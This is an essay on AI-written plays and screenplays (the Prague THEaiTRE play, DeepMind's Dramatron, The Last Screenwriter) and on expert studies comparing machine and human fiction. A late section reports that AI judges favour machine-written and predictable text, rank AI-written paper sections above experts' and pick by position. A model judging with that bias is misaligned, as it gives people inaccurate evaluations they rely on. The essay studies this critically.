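Rosa and colleagues estimated that the tool had written over 90 percent of the text. Van Heerden, Duman and Bas (2023), in *Performing the Post-Anthropocene*, put the share at 92 percent of the characters' lines. The team published the script with the human changes marked, so anyone can check the figure. But the figure counts only the words that reached the stage. It leaves out seven of the tool's 15 scenes, which the theatre did not use, and the lines that the dramaturg had already rejected. People also cut and reordered lines, gave some to other characters and corrected the Czech that a translation program had made from GPT-2's English.

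The theatre's staff also wrote all the stage directions, after tests of machine-written ones disappointed the team. Machine-written stage directions had caused the most trouble in *Sunspring*. The makers of *Sunspring* took a larger share of their script from the machine and discarded less of its output, so the Prague play gives a more favourable impression of its model's writing.

Van Heerden and colleagues found little action and no plot in the play, only a string of encounters. Some lines are good, such as when the Robot tells a masseuse, "I'm sorry I didn't take better care of my binary self." But the characters' personalities switch and merge, and Rosa and colleagues noticed that the model seemed to keep lines consistent with the preceding text regardless of who was speaking.

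The play opened online on 26 February 2021, and 18,450 devices tuned in, according to the project's website, THEaiTRE's *Může robot napsat divadelní hru?*. It then ran about once a month for two years. The last performance was on 4 February 2023, according to *AI*, Švanda Theatre's page for the show. Spectators laughed, stayed to the end and were often surprised that an hour had passed. They rated it 61 percent on a major Czech theatre website, in the bottom quarter but above some human-written plays, including a few from the same theatre.

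Most professional critics responded negatively, with some surprise. Rosa (2022), in *THEaiTRE*, summarized their view as "AI cannot write a good play yet, but the evening was entertaining." Younger Theatre's critic scored *AI* 4.0 but still concluded that a robot cannot write a play. Spectators had bought tickets to see what a machine could do, as the festival audience for *Sunspring* had, and the theatre advertised the play that way. After each performance, project experts explained how it worked, and some spectators preferred the explanation to the play.

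The people who worked with the script liked it much less. They told the researchers that it had taken more labor than writing a play by hand and that the result was much worse. Actors could not understand their characters and sometimes had to ignore gaps in the logic. Several, including some atheists, complained that the script had no soul. They said that with an obscure human play, an actor can enjoy looking for what the author meant, even without finding it. With this script, they knew there was no intended meaning to find and that they would have to invent one. Goodwin had said cheerfully that it is up to the actor to supply the meaning, but the Prague cast found doing so for an hour exhausting. They also knew who had written the script, so Rosa suspects that some of their dislike was prejudice against AI. They could imagine using such a tool to write about 10 percent of a play, rather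 than most of it.

For a second play, *Permeation*, the team tried to fix the lack of plot by planning the story in advance. A model trained on plot summaries wrote a synopsis, and the tool fed its sentences into the script one at a time, whenever the operator thought the story should move on. The scriptwriting model saw only the sentences the play had already reached, so it kept drifting from what was planned next. The operators found this frustrating, and the script had more breaks than before. They dropped the synopsis, and *Permeation* had two staged readings.

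### Dramatron

Researchers at DeepMind got much further with the same idea. In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) presented Dramatron, a program that has a language model write a script from the top down. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and did not train it further for drama. Each prompt instead included a few worked examples, taken either from Euripides' *Medea* or from science fiction films.

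The writer begins with a logline, a sentence or two that sums up the central conflict. For example, a lighthouse keeper who lied about a shipwreck has to shelter the sister of a drowned sailor. Dramatron uses the logline to prompt the model for titles, then for a list of characters with descriptions. From the logline and the characters, the model generates the plot as a list of scenes. Each scene at this stage has a place name, a position in the dramatic arc (such as "climax") and a short summary of what happens, which screenwriters call a beat. The model then describes each place. Finally, it writes the dialogue for each scene from a prompt that contains the logline, the place, the characters present and the beats of that scene and the one before. Feeding the output of one prompt into the next is called prompt chaining.

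Planning helped because Chinchilla's window held only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, while an hour of theatre is perhaps 9,000 words. If the model wrote the lighthouse play straight through, it would reach the last scene with only the latest sixth of the play in its window, and the lie from the opening would no longer be there. A list of twelve scenes at 40 words each takes up fewer than 500 words, so the lie can still be in the window when the model decides how the play ends. The beat for the final scene can then mention the lie, and the model needs only that beat to write the scene's dialogue.

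Along with the much larger model, this explains why planning worked better here than in Prague. Dramatron settles all the beats before it writes any dialogue, and it writes each scene from its own beat, so a scene that goes off course cannot throw off the next one. But it also writes each scene without seeing the dialogue in the others. If the keeper reveals the truth in scene four, it is still a secret in scene five. One of the professionals who tried the tool called the effect jarring.

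Fifteen professionals from theatre, film and television were paid £100 an hour to take part in the study. In sessions of about two hours, each wrote a script with Dramatron and discussed it with the researchers. At every step they could ask for another version, have the model continue, or edit the text by hand. Nearly all liked working from an outline, which was the part they edited least. Thirteen filled in a survey afterwards. Twelve of these said the output surprised them and ten said they enjoyed the work, but only six were proud of the result, and more than half did not feel the script was theirs.

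In interviews, participants complained that characters walked on and said exactly what they wanted, which one playwright recognized as a habit of students. The dialogue had no subtext, the meaning an audience understands without hearing it said. One person got a whole scene about a broken boiler. Others said that the female characters existed mainly in relation to men, and that the model wrote in things a theatre can't easily put on stage, such as a cat. One participant predicted that AI would never write *Casablanca* but might manage "genre boxed storytelling". Two playwrights objected to having to start with a logline, which they said suits television. They start from a theme and often discover the characters last.

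The lack of subtext may be a side effect of the planning. A beat states what the scene is about, and the model then writes dialogue to match, so the characters tend to say the beat aloud. Human writers also work from outlines, but they know to keep the outline hidden. One participant noticed that an element from the logline became the main thing the characters talked about, and cited a rule from improvisation against naming the subject of a scene.

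The Dramatron study is good evidence of what professionals thought of the tool. It's weaker evidence that planning improves coherence, because no participant wrote a script with the same model but without a plan, and no outside judge compared the scripts blind. The researchers also kept improving the tool between sessions. The closest comparison came from a participant who had used GPT-2 or GPT-3 without a plan and found Dramatron "so much cleaner".

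In August 2022, five of the scripts were staged at the Edmonton International Fringe Theatre Festival in Canada. Each cast opened a sealed envelope on stage, read the first half of a script cold, then improvised the rest. Two reviewers were delighted. One wrote that the show proved AI can write a hit Fringe play, and the other thought the flat dialogue suited the deadpan improvisers. The format was clever, but it was a poor test of the scripts. The main benefit of planning is that an ending can resolve what the beginning set up, and the human performers made up the endings.

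### The Last Screenwriter

About a year after the Prague premiere, Rudolf Rosa predicted in *Rudolf Rosa*, an interview with the Czech AI organization prg.ai, that within a few years a machine would write a play without the faults of his own. He expected it to be "formally high quality, but not very artistically valuable". The Swiss director Peter Luisi came close to testing this prediction with *The Last Screenwriter* (2024), a feature film whose script he credited to ChatGPT.

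Luisi had made eight feature films and received three Swiss Film Award nominations for screenwriting. In December 2023 he asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, for the plot of a film about a screenwriter who realizes that AI writes better than he does. According to NZ Herald's *The ChatGPT-generated drama The Last Screenwriter won't win any Oscars*, the fullest account of what followed, he had the program develop the characters, flesh out the story and write the scenes over four days, producing a 61-page screenplay. Dramatron works in nearly the same order, but it uses fixed prompts where Luisi guided the program himself.

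In *The Project*, Luisi set out the rules he had followed. He could not rearrange scenes, change words or add his own ideas, and the actors could not change words on set either. Human professionals did everything else, because he did not want the script to fail through poor execution. He spent a Swiss government grant of about £750,000 on the film, and could not raise any more money once he told people what it was.

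Luisi did cut some scenes for length, though. When characters changed sex between scenes or their motives were unclear, he told ChatGPT to rework the material. He compared his role to that of a director, writing assistant or editor, and said no writers' union would give him a screenwriting credit. He is probably right, since ChatGPT wrote every sentence. But he had to notice the problems himself, and he has decades of practice at doing so. A novice who typed the same first prompt and accepted whatever came back would have had a worse film.

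The premiere was due at the Prince Charles Cinema in London on 23 June 2024. Luisi told Screen Daily that the cinema had watched the film before approving the booking. He then paid the cinema to advertise the screening to its customers. After the first post on X, the cinema stopped the advertising and the next morning cancelled the screening because 160 people had complained overnight. Hughes (2024), in *'It was an experiment I couldn't resist'*, put the number of complaints at 200. In a public statement, the cinema cited its audience's concern about "the use of AI in place of a writer".

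Those complaints were about the use of AI. They cannot have been about quality, because the public had not seen the film, and the cinema, which had, had agreed to show it. One person wrote that AI is plagiarism, and a lifetime member of the cinema accused it of giving a platform to work that undermines the creative process. Hollywood's writers had gone on strike the year before, partly over fears about AI. Luisi said that he was not trying to make money from the film, and the NZ Herald critic argued that it had cost no writer a job, because the reason for making it was to do without one.

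He held the premiere at another London venue on the same day and released the film free online on 5 July. Sheepshanks (2024), who attended the premiere, wrote that the quality of the screenplay hardly seemed to matter there compared with the fact that a machine had written it.

Critics who did care about quality were mostly unkind to *The Last Screenwriter*. Kevin Maher of *The Times* called ChatGPT "clearly a moron" in a review quoted on Rotten Tomatoes. Another critic, in Book & Film Globe's *Is 'The Last Screenwriter' Any Good?*, found humdrum clichés, a wife and child with almost no character and basic errors of grammar. The screenplay also contained "deleted scenes" that had never existed, presumably because published screenplays often include some. The NZ Herald's reviewer thought every sentence was "the most obvious version of itself" but was sometimes surprised by a literary reference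 or some foreshadowing. The reviewer also noticed that the troubled writer is called Jack, like the one in *The Shining*.

None of these critics judged blind, and a few reviews are a small sample. Still, the faults they describe differ from those of *Sunspring*. They could follow the story, and none compared the film to David Lynch, but they were bored. The Dramatron participants had complained of the same overly explicit dialogue two years earlier, with a different company's model.

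The protest and the reviews point to two separate human advantages. A better model could satisfy the critics by writing a better script, but that would only give the protesters more to fear. The film's ending supports the protesters' view by reassuring the audience that art needs the human touch. Many human stories about AI end this way, so a program that predicts likely text would naturally produce the same ending.

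### What longer context and larger models fixed

The neural network behind *Sunspring* compressed all the text it had processed into a fixed-length list of numbers. GPT-2 and its successors use the Transformer, which keeps a separate record of every token in its window. At each step, a mechanism called attention scores those records for their relevance to the next word and draws mostly on the highest-scoring ones. The model can therefore use a mention of a character picking up a shotgun 900 tokens ago almost as easily as one from the previous line, but it loses that mention entirely once it falls outside the window.

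Context windows stayed short at first because the memory that attention needed grew with the square of the window's length. Doubling the window from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens took four times the memory. Engineers have since found ways around much of this, and current models, as Rosa noted, accept millions of tokens.

| Script or system | Text in view | Equivalent in English words | What the writing held together |
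|---|---|---|---|
| *Sunspring* (2016) | probably about 170 characters per training stretch | 30 | a line or two of dialogue |
| *AI: When a Robot Writes a Play* (2021) | 1,024 tokens | 750 | a scene, loosely |
| Dramatron (2022) | 2,048 tokens | 1,500 | an outline of the whole script, and each scene by itself |
| Models of 2026 | 1 million tokens or more | 750,000 | room for a full script many times over |

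An hour-long play is about 12,000 tokens long, and GPT-2 could process only about a twelfth of that at once. A model with a million-token window can use the entire play so far when writing each line, so the plot no longer has to break down because the beginning doesn't fit in the window. The model can also use facts invented in other scenes, which Dramatron could not do when writing a scene.

Some of the trouble had little to do with length. GPT-2 merged its characters' personalities within a single scene, even though their earlier lines were still in its context window. Larger models, trained on more text, are much better at keeping track of characters, although GPT-4 still changed characters' sex during a 61-page script. Rosa observed that models still struggle with long, unstructured texts and with complex decisions that they have to make in a single token, which is why developers have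 them reason in several steps before answering. Dramatron planned in order to save space, but planning is still useful when space is plentiful, because a model that has written down who the murderer is can write the clues to fit.

The change from models that continue text to models that follow instructions mattered at least as much to the people involved. In the Dramatron study, one professional asked whether anyone had tried giving the system notes, the comments a director or producer sends back on a draft. Luisi could do that about fifteen months later. The dramaturg in Prague could only reject a line and hope for a better one, whereas Luisi could say what was wrong and the model would attempt a repair, so one person got a feature-length script in four days.

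### Scripts and films of 2025 and 2026

All three productions reached their audiences through actors, and the audiences knew that a machine was involved. Recent studies have moved closer to testing the writing alone. *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025) splits the writing of a screenplay into two stages and uses a test built from 32 scenes in four television series. More than 20 experienced writers of Chinese television drama scored every screenplay, and the researchers averaged the scores for each. The researchers compared commercial systems with models they had fine-tuned, some with as few as 14 billion parameters. Working screenwriters who all read the same pages are better judges of the writing than a festival jury that sees the finished film. But a scene lasts a few minutes, so the test can't show whether a model can sustain a plot for two hours.

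*CML-Bench* (2025) has a similar limit, since its creators acknowledge that its scripts lean toward English-language classics. They collected excerpts from 100 classic film scripts and identified three important qualities: coherent dialogue, consistent characters and a reasonable plot. They turned these into eight automatic measures, found that the measures agreed well with human preferences, and used a structured prompt to get better scripts out of language models.

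*Sunspring* would have done badly on all three qualities, so the benchmark tracks progress since 2016. But it doesn't cover subtext or surprise, the qualities critics have missed most since the plots started to make sense. A script could have coherent dialogue, consistent characters and a sensible plot and still consist entirely of the most obvious sentences.

In produced films, attention has moved from AI-written scripts to AI-generated images. Director Zack London's dystopian science fiction film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reported that generative AI had made every image in it. About 31 people worked on the film, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), and the Academy ruled it ineligible for the animated feature Oscar. The film consists of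 vignettes, including a fight to the death between a man and a mollusk, so, like the Prague play, it does not have to sustain a single plot.

"Fully AI" here describes the images, not who wrote the script. *The Last Screenwriter* was almost the reverse, since a machine did the writing and human professionals made everything viewers see and hear. A hostile review such as Bleasdale's *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie* is therefore hard to use as evidence about screenwriting, and so is a box-office success.

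The published evidence on complete scripts is still mostly about models from 2023 or earlier. By then, one experienced person giving notes could get a chatbot to write a complete feature screenplay in a week that was possible to follow but dull. Today's models are far more capable. Professional screenwriters could test how much of the dullness remains by reading full-length human and machine-written scripts without knowing who wrote them.

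Most working writers and artists use AI in a more limited way than in Luisi's experiment. Rosa wrote that professionals typically use it as an assistant and take at most a small part of the finished work from it. The Prague theatre team had similarly proposed a share of 10 percent.

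## What expert judges find when they compare stories

The critics who disliked *The Last Screenwriter* knew that ChatGPT had written it, and each applied their own standard. Since 2023, computer scientists have used versions of a stricter method from psychology to compare stories by language models with stories by trained or published writers, usually without telling the judges who wrote which. Expert judges have preferred the human stories by wide margins when the models worked from a prompt alone, but most of those models date from 2023 and 2024.

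### Rating by consensus

The Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982, asks experts to judge creative work with almost no instructions. Everyone in a study does the same task. In one study, students looked at a drawing of a girl and a boy and wrote a story that included both, and experts rated each story's creativity from 1 to 5. For fiction, the experts might be writers, editors or creative writing teachers. They work alone, without being given a definition of creativity, and look at all the stories before rating any. They rate the stories relative to one another rather than against an outside standard. The researchers then check how closely the ratings agree and, if they agree well, treat the average as a measure of creativity.

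According to Cseh and Jeffries in *A scattered CAT*, Amabile reasoned that experts in a field largely share an unspoken sense of what is creative. Relying on their judgment avoids the difficulty Frey and Osborne raised in 2013, that human creative values are hard to state.

The technique works only if the judges know the field. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reviews the research on how much they need to know. Poets, teachers and editors mostly agree with one another, but untrained readers are much less consistent. When 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the same 205 poems, the non-experts disagreed among themselves, and their ratings did not match the experts'.

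Because the ratings are relative, a 3 in one study does not mean the same as a 3 in another. A machine story will look worse among prizewinners than among homework assignments. Comparing average scores from different years therefore cannot show that machines are catching up. Comparing how often judges preferred the machine's text is safer, though the result still depends on who the human writers were.

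### Fourteen questions about a short story

A single rating also does not explain what a story lacks. Psychologists have long used the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking to measure separate parts of creativity. A test might ask people to list unusual uses for an object. Scorers then look at how many ideas each person has (fluency), how many different kinds (flexibility), how unusual they are (originality) and how detailed they are (elaboration).

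In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) adapted these four headings to finished stories. Eight people with professional or academic training in writing proposed 126 measures, which the researchers merged into 14 yes-or-no questions, five under fluency and three under each of the other headings. The meanings of the headings changed slightly. Fluency, for instance, now covers pacing and endings.

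The researchers then took 12 short stories that *The New Yorker* had published between 2020 and 2023, by writers such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarized each plot in a sentence, and people checked the summaries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from each summary, about as long as the original. This made 48 stories in 12 groups of four, and the stories in each group shared a plot.

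Ten new experts judged the stories: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with a master of fine arts degree (MFA). Three of them read each group of stories, in shuffled order and without names. They answered all 14 questions about every story and gave a reason for each answer, giving 2,016 answers in total. The figures below are the percentages of "yes" answers to six of the questions and to all 14 together.

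| Question, shortened | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 22 | 33 | 56 | 92 | 0.27 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 8 | 19 | 33 | 92 | 0.48 |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 17 | 42 | 58 | 94 | 0.33 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 3 | 44 | 19 | 92 | 0.40 |
| Is the form original? | 3 | 8 | 0 | 64 | 0.41 |
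| Is there meaning below the surface? | 3 | 11 | 6 | 89 | 0.66 |
| All 14 questions | 9 | 28 | 30 | 85 | 0.41 |

The question about clichés shows how the experts worked. In one group of stories, about a woman named Barbara, an expert praised the *New Yorker* version for the moment when she slides her sunglasses down and everything goes darker, and for running a rabbi's words together to suggest his drone. In the GPT-3.5 version, reality hits Barbara "like a tidal wave". An expert thought that the GPT-4 version flattened its characters into religious and cultural stereotypes. Claude's version avoided worn phrases, but an expert found its ideas and themes hackneyed. A computer therefore could not answer the question by searching for stock expressions, because a story can be trite without containing any.

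The gap between the machine stories and those from *The New Yorker* was widest on subtext, which Dramatron's users had also found lacking. In Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", a couple discuss an abortion without ever naming it. In one of the machine stories, a character tells another that they have been "avoiding the inevitable" and have grown closer, and the other asks how to "navigate this complexity". One expert remarked that the lines work as clumsy exposition but not as something one person would say to another. Several experts also noticed that the machines had trouble ending their stories. Near the end, a story would shift from the characters themselves to their legacy and the world at large.

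The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the experts always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Overall, about 38 percent of the answers were "yes". Two experts guessing at that rate would agree about 53 percent of the time, so a kappa of 0.41 means that they agreed about 72 percent of the time. They were more consistent about how many questions a story passed than about which ones. The correlation between their totals was 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

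That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the gap between the human and machine stories was so wide. Judges who only separated the two groups would have had similar totals. The judges might agree much less about two good stories by people.

When the experts ranked each group by preference, they put the *New Yorker* story first in 32 of 36 rankings. But the comparison favored the human stories in several ways. The magazine's editors had already selected and presumably polished them, while nobody chose the best of several attempts by each model. The experts who devised the questions had refined them while reading a *New Yorker* story. The researchers also made the models expand their stories, in up to 20 rounds, to match the length of the originals, which probably added padding. The models did have one advantage, since they did not have to invent a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues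 also left out stories by amateurs, so their results can't show whether the models of 2023 wrote better than most people.

### Patricio Pron against GPT-4

In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) gave the same assignment to GPT-4 Turbo and the novelist Patricio Pron. They wanted a contest like the chess match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, so they chose one very good writer. Pron, who writes in Spanish, has won the Alfaguara novel prize, and the magazine *Granta* named him one of the best young writers in the language.

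Pron and GPT-4 each made up 30 titles for imaginary films, then each wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for all 60 titles. GPT-4 wrote its synopses in both Spanish and English, which brought the total to 180 texts. Its prompt named Pron and his prizes and asked for synopses that would appeal to critics and audiences and have literary value. The researchers did not refine the prompt further because they thought that would amount to helping GPT-4. They set the temperature at 1 because GPT-4's grammar sometimes suffered at higher settings.

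Six critics and literature scholars judged the texts without knowing who wrote them. Three read everything in Spanish. The other three, who were bilingual, read Pron's texts in Spanish and GPT-4's in English. The rating scheme followed Boden's definition of creativity as novelty, surprise and value. The researchers combined novelty and surprise into originality and treated value as attractiveness. The judges rated the attractiveness and originality of the title, style and theme on a scale from 0 to 3. They also rated overall creativity and judged whether the text deserved a place in an anthology and whether its author had a voice of their own.

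Pron scored higher than GPT-4 on every criterion. He averaged 1.94 for creativity, roughly double GPT-4's score in either language. For originality of style, he averaged 1.70, against 0.63 for GPT-4 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4's synopses received the top mark for creativity 11 times, but never from two judges for the same synopsis.

GPT-4 received higher marks when it worked from Pron's titles than from its own, by 57 percent for originality of style and 45 percent for anthology potential. Both differences were statistically significant, but its gain in overall creativity was not. Its marks for originality of style were still less than half of Pron's. Pron also did slightly better with GPT-4's titles than with his own, scoring 9 percent higher for creativity. He explained that he hadn't liked GPT-4's titles at all and had tried to take them in completely different directions.

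The improvement in GPT-4's marks supports Frey and Osborne's view that much of the creativity in machine writing comes from whoever writes the prompt. Marco and colleagues went further, suggesting that a good title may be enough to make someone a co-author. But that would also make GPT-4 a co-author of the synopses Pron wrote from its titles. A more telling difference is that GPT-4 mostly wrote what a dull title suggested, while Pron tried to get away from it.

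The judges were only partly blind to authorship. They had to guess whether a person or a machine wrote each text, and they got better at spotting GPT-4 over time. The bilingual judges also had a clue, because GPT-4 wrote every English text, but on average they guessed no better than the others. If some judges gave texts lower scores because they suspected a machine wrote them, the gap in scores exaggerates the difference in quality, but suspicion is unlikely to explain all of a twofold difference.

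The researchers concluded that matching average writers is much easier than matching the best ones. Frey and Osborne had expected this, writing in 2023 that AI would compete with average talent rather than with stars. But the contest tested only one star writer, and only on synopses. A synopsis can be original without the scenes and dialogue that a story needs, so GPT-4 may have had an easier task than in *Art or Artifice*.

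### Has the gap narrowed?

Ismayilzada (2025) compared newer models with less famous people, asking 60 models and 60 people to write five-sentence stories from cue words. By automatic measures, the models' stories were stylistically complex but less novel, surprising and diverse than those of average human writers, and expert ratings generally agreed. This is surprising after *Pron vs Prompt*, because the people here were not professionals. The result may partly reflect the task, since five sentences leave little room for anything except an unusual idea.

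*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the most recent large expert test of prompted models, with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American MFA programs. Each writer chose acclaimed authors from a list of 50 and imitated them in passages of 200 to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the passage to be written. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material. The writers then judged the passages, though never their own. Three of them compared each human passage with a machine passage on the same content, without being told that either was by a machine, and the majority decided.

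The experts preferred the human writing in 82.7 percent of cases, but the result reversed when the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's books. The experts cited narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax as reasons for their choices. The companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), defends using writers as judges on the grounds that a good writer is probably also a good reader.

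Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, put the earlier studies on a similar scale by converting judges' scores into preferences between pairs of texts. Experts favored the machine's text about 2 percent of the time in *Art or Artifice*, about 13 percent in *Pron vs Prompt* and about 17 percent in the 2026 paper. Better models probably explain some of this rise, but these studies can't show how much, because the human competition also became weaker and the passages became shorter. The human writers went from published *New Yorker* authors to one prizewinner to writers mostly still in training. A passage of 400 words also doesn't need the kind of ending that gave machines away in 2023.

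All three studies also tested no models newer than 2024. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a writing tool that its creators built with writers, notes that the creative writing of newer models appears to be improving. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, a leaderboard on which professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing, provides some evidence on current models. Claude Fable 5 led it with 1,118 points, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1,075. The ranking compares models only with one another, so it cannot show how close the leader is to a human writer. Surge AI also reports that top models still lose track of details. In one story, someone sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. The company sells training data, including human expertise, so it has a commercial interest in finding faults that only experts notice. But anyone can check the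 diner mistake, and *Sunspring* has mistakes of that kind in every scene.

Repeating one of the older experiments with a 2026 model and the same type of human writer would give a direct answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues published their experts' answers so that others could do this. The repeat would need new human stories, because a current model may well have been trained on the old ones, and a one-sentence plot summary could prompt it to reproduce them.

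### Language models as judges

Such experiments are rare partly because expert judging is slow and expensive. In *Art or Artifice*, judging one story took about half an hour and cost $20. A language model could do it for pennies, and a reliable one could also help train other models to write. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude the same 14 questions about the same 48 stories.

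They asked the models to reason before answering. To judge whether a story's world was believable to the senses, a model first had to list everything in the story that appealed to each of the five senses and then answer yes or no. The kappa for agreement between the models' answers and the experts' majority verdict was 0.00 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 0.09 for Claude. The average kappas over all 14 questions were between −0.01 and 0.04, so the models agreed with the experts about as often as would be expected by chance. The procedure may have been part of the problem, because almost any story contains some sights and sounds to list, and a long list does not show that the details make a place convincing.

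Researchers have since trained models specifically to judge. A reward model gives a text a score that should predict which of two texts people will prefer. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the probability that people prefer text A to text B is

e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices.

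*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit and tested them on another 2,480. The models agreed with human preferences 78 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 50 percent for guessing. These figures are much better than those from 2023, but the preferences came from Reddit users rather than experts. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five sets of writing preferences into a benchmark, on which leading models did little better than chance at judging the quality of writing. Reward models trained on professional writers' corrections to machine-written text did much better. So a model can learn some of what experts value, but it seems to need examples from experts.

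General-purpose models also favor machine writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by people from an online writing forum with 100 by five language models. Human raters gave the two groups nearly equal marks for creativity, 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine ones. An AI judge gave every machine story a perfect 5 for several qualities, including creativity, originality and value, and marked the human stories lower on all 11. It also ranked the human stories poorly, and its marks for surprise had essentially no relation to the human raters' marks.

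Tutone and colleagues also measured each story's perplexity, which is high when a model has trouble predicting the words. The AI judge tended to give higher marks for originality and novelty to stories it could predict more easily, which is nearly the opposite of what originality means. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) presents evidence against post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, as the source of this preference. In its experiments, models at several stages of training wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by a different family of models. Post-training made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preference for predictable writing as judges. If a judge prefers predictable stories, it may have learned to do so from the ordinary text it first trained on.

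The order of the stories also matters. In *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on teaching small models to write long stories, two AI judges compared each pair of stories twice, in opposite orders. When its own scores for the two stories were fairly close, the judge labeled Pro gave the same verdict both times for only 31 percent of pairs. Choosing at random would have given 50 percent, so this judge was mostly choosing by position. The order mattered much less when one story was far better than the other.

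Removing the author's name isn't enough to make an AI judge impartial. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) shows that a current model such as Claude Fable 5.2 can recognize machine-written prose about as well as specialized detection software, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) left GPT-4 off its panel of AI judges because GPT-4 had written some of the texts. That stops a model from judging its own work, but the remaining judges could still prefer machine-written text.

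These biases could spread to new models, because a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts will produce more of whatever the judge rates highly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes this danger for academic papers. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as judges, they ranked sections written by AI above sections written by expert researchers, and they did so every time when the scoring criteria were written by a model. The study then revised the criteria until the human sections ranked higher, and the result held for papers not used in the revision. It assumed from the start that the expert sections were better, so the reversal shows that a judge can learn to prefer expert writing, but not that this preference is correct.

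High marks from an AI judge are therefore weak evidence against the claim that people write better than machines. This also affects benchmarks such as Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, in which models wrote short stories that included ten assigned elements and a panel of AI judges scored them from 0 to 10. The benchmark's creator later switched to ratings that depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a model's rating can change when its stories have not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore froze its version at the final 0–10 scores. The same difficulty affects human experts who rate by consensus.

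### Whose taste counts

A skeptic can accept the expert results and still ask why a few professors and literary agents should decide what good writing is. Chakrabarty and colleagues raised this problem themselves, because their questions reflect the taste of a small group trained in "highbrow" Western fiction. One question favors several points of view, which puts a story with a single narrator at a disadvantage. Another favors a satisfying ending, which Brecht deliberately withheld from his audiences. A third favors a new form, which is unfair to a writer who does something clever within an old one.

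*The Reader is the Metric* gives the objection some statistical support. The researchers used five earlier datasets containing 1,471 stories and the judgments of 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and how much the emotional tone varied. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, then examined which features each model relied on. The readers fell into two groups, although the researchers had not told the program who was an expert. Most lay readers were in the group that gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while most experts were in the group that gave more weight to the development of themes and to variety in rhythm and feeling. Studies that seem to contradict each other may therefore be reporting the tastes of different judges, and lay readers often prefer the machine's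 text.

Some researchers consult both experts and general readers. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) proposes that literature specialists judge very short Spanish stories by literary standards, while general readers report how accessible and engaging they are. This is sensible for a publisher, who needs to know both. It does not settle which group is right when they disagree, and there may be no right answer.

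The experts' verdict matters even if their taste is only one standard among several. People who claim a human advantage in literary fiction usually mean an advantage by the standards of people who read a lot of it. Someone who has read hundreds of stories will notice that "inky" darkness keeps turning up, as the judges in *Art or Artifice* did, while a newcomer may find the phrase fresh. Their judgments differ because of knowledge as well as taste. Expert judgment also matters in practice because editors and literary agents, not ordinary readers, decide most of what reaches bookshops.

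The experts may agree because they had similar training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who argued that university writing programs have greatly influenced American fiction and ideas of good writing. Nearly all of their own judges came through such programs, as did several of those in *Art or Artifice*, and judges with a common education may share its prejudices. *Pron vs Prompt* provides a partial check. Its critics and scholars specialized in Spanish or English literature, used a different scheme based on Boden's definition, and read a Spanish-language novelist rather than American magazine fiction, and they also preferred the human writer. Nobody has yet run the same kind of test with, say, editors of romance or crime novels, who have just as much experience but may care less about subtext and more about whether the reader keeps reading.

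## Models trained on a single author's books

The MFA writers who rejected the prose of prompted models also judged passages from GPT-4o after researchers had fine-tuned it on the complete works of the author it was imitating. This time the writers chose the machine's passage more often than a fellow writer's. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon of the University of Michigan, reports the full results, including those for ordinary readers. These results bear directly on Frey and Osborne's argument that models drift toward average writing.

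### The contest

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose the 50 authors, who range from Virginia Woolf and Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang and Sally Rooney and include eight Nobel laureates. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human-written passages. The writers took as long as they liked and earned $75 a passage.

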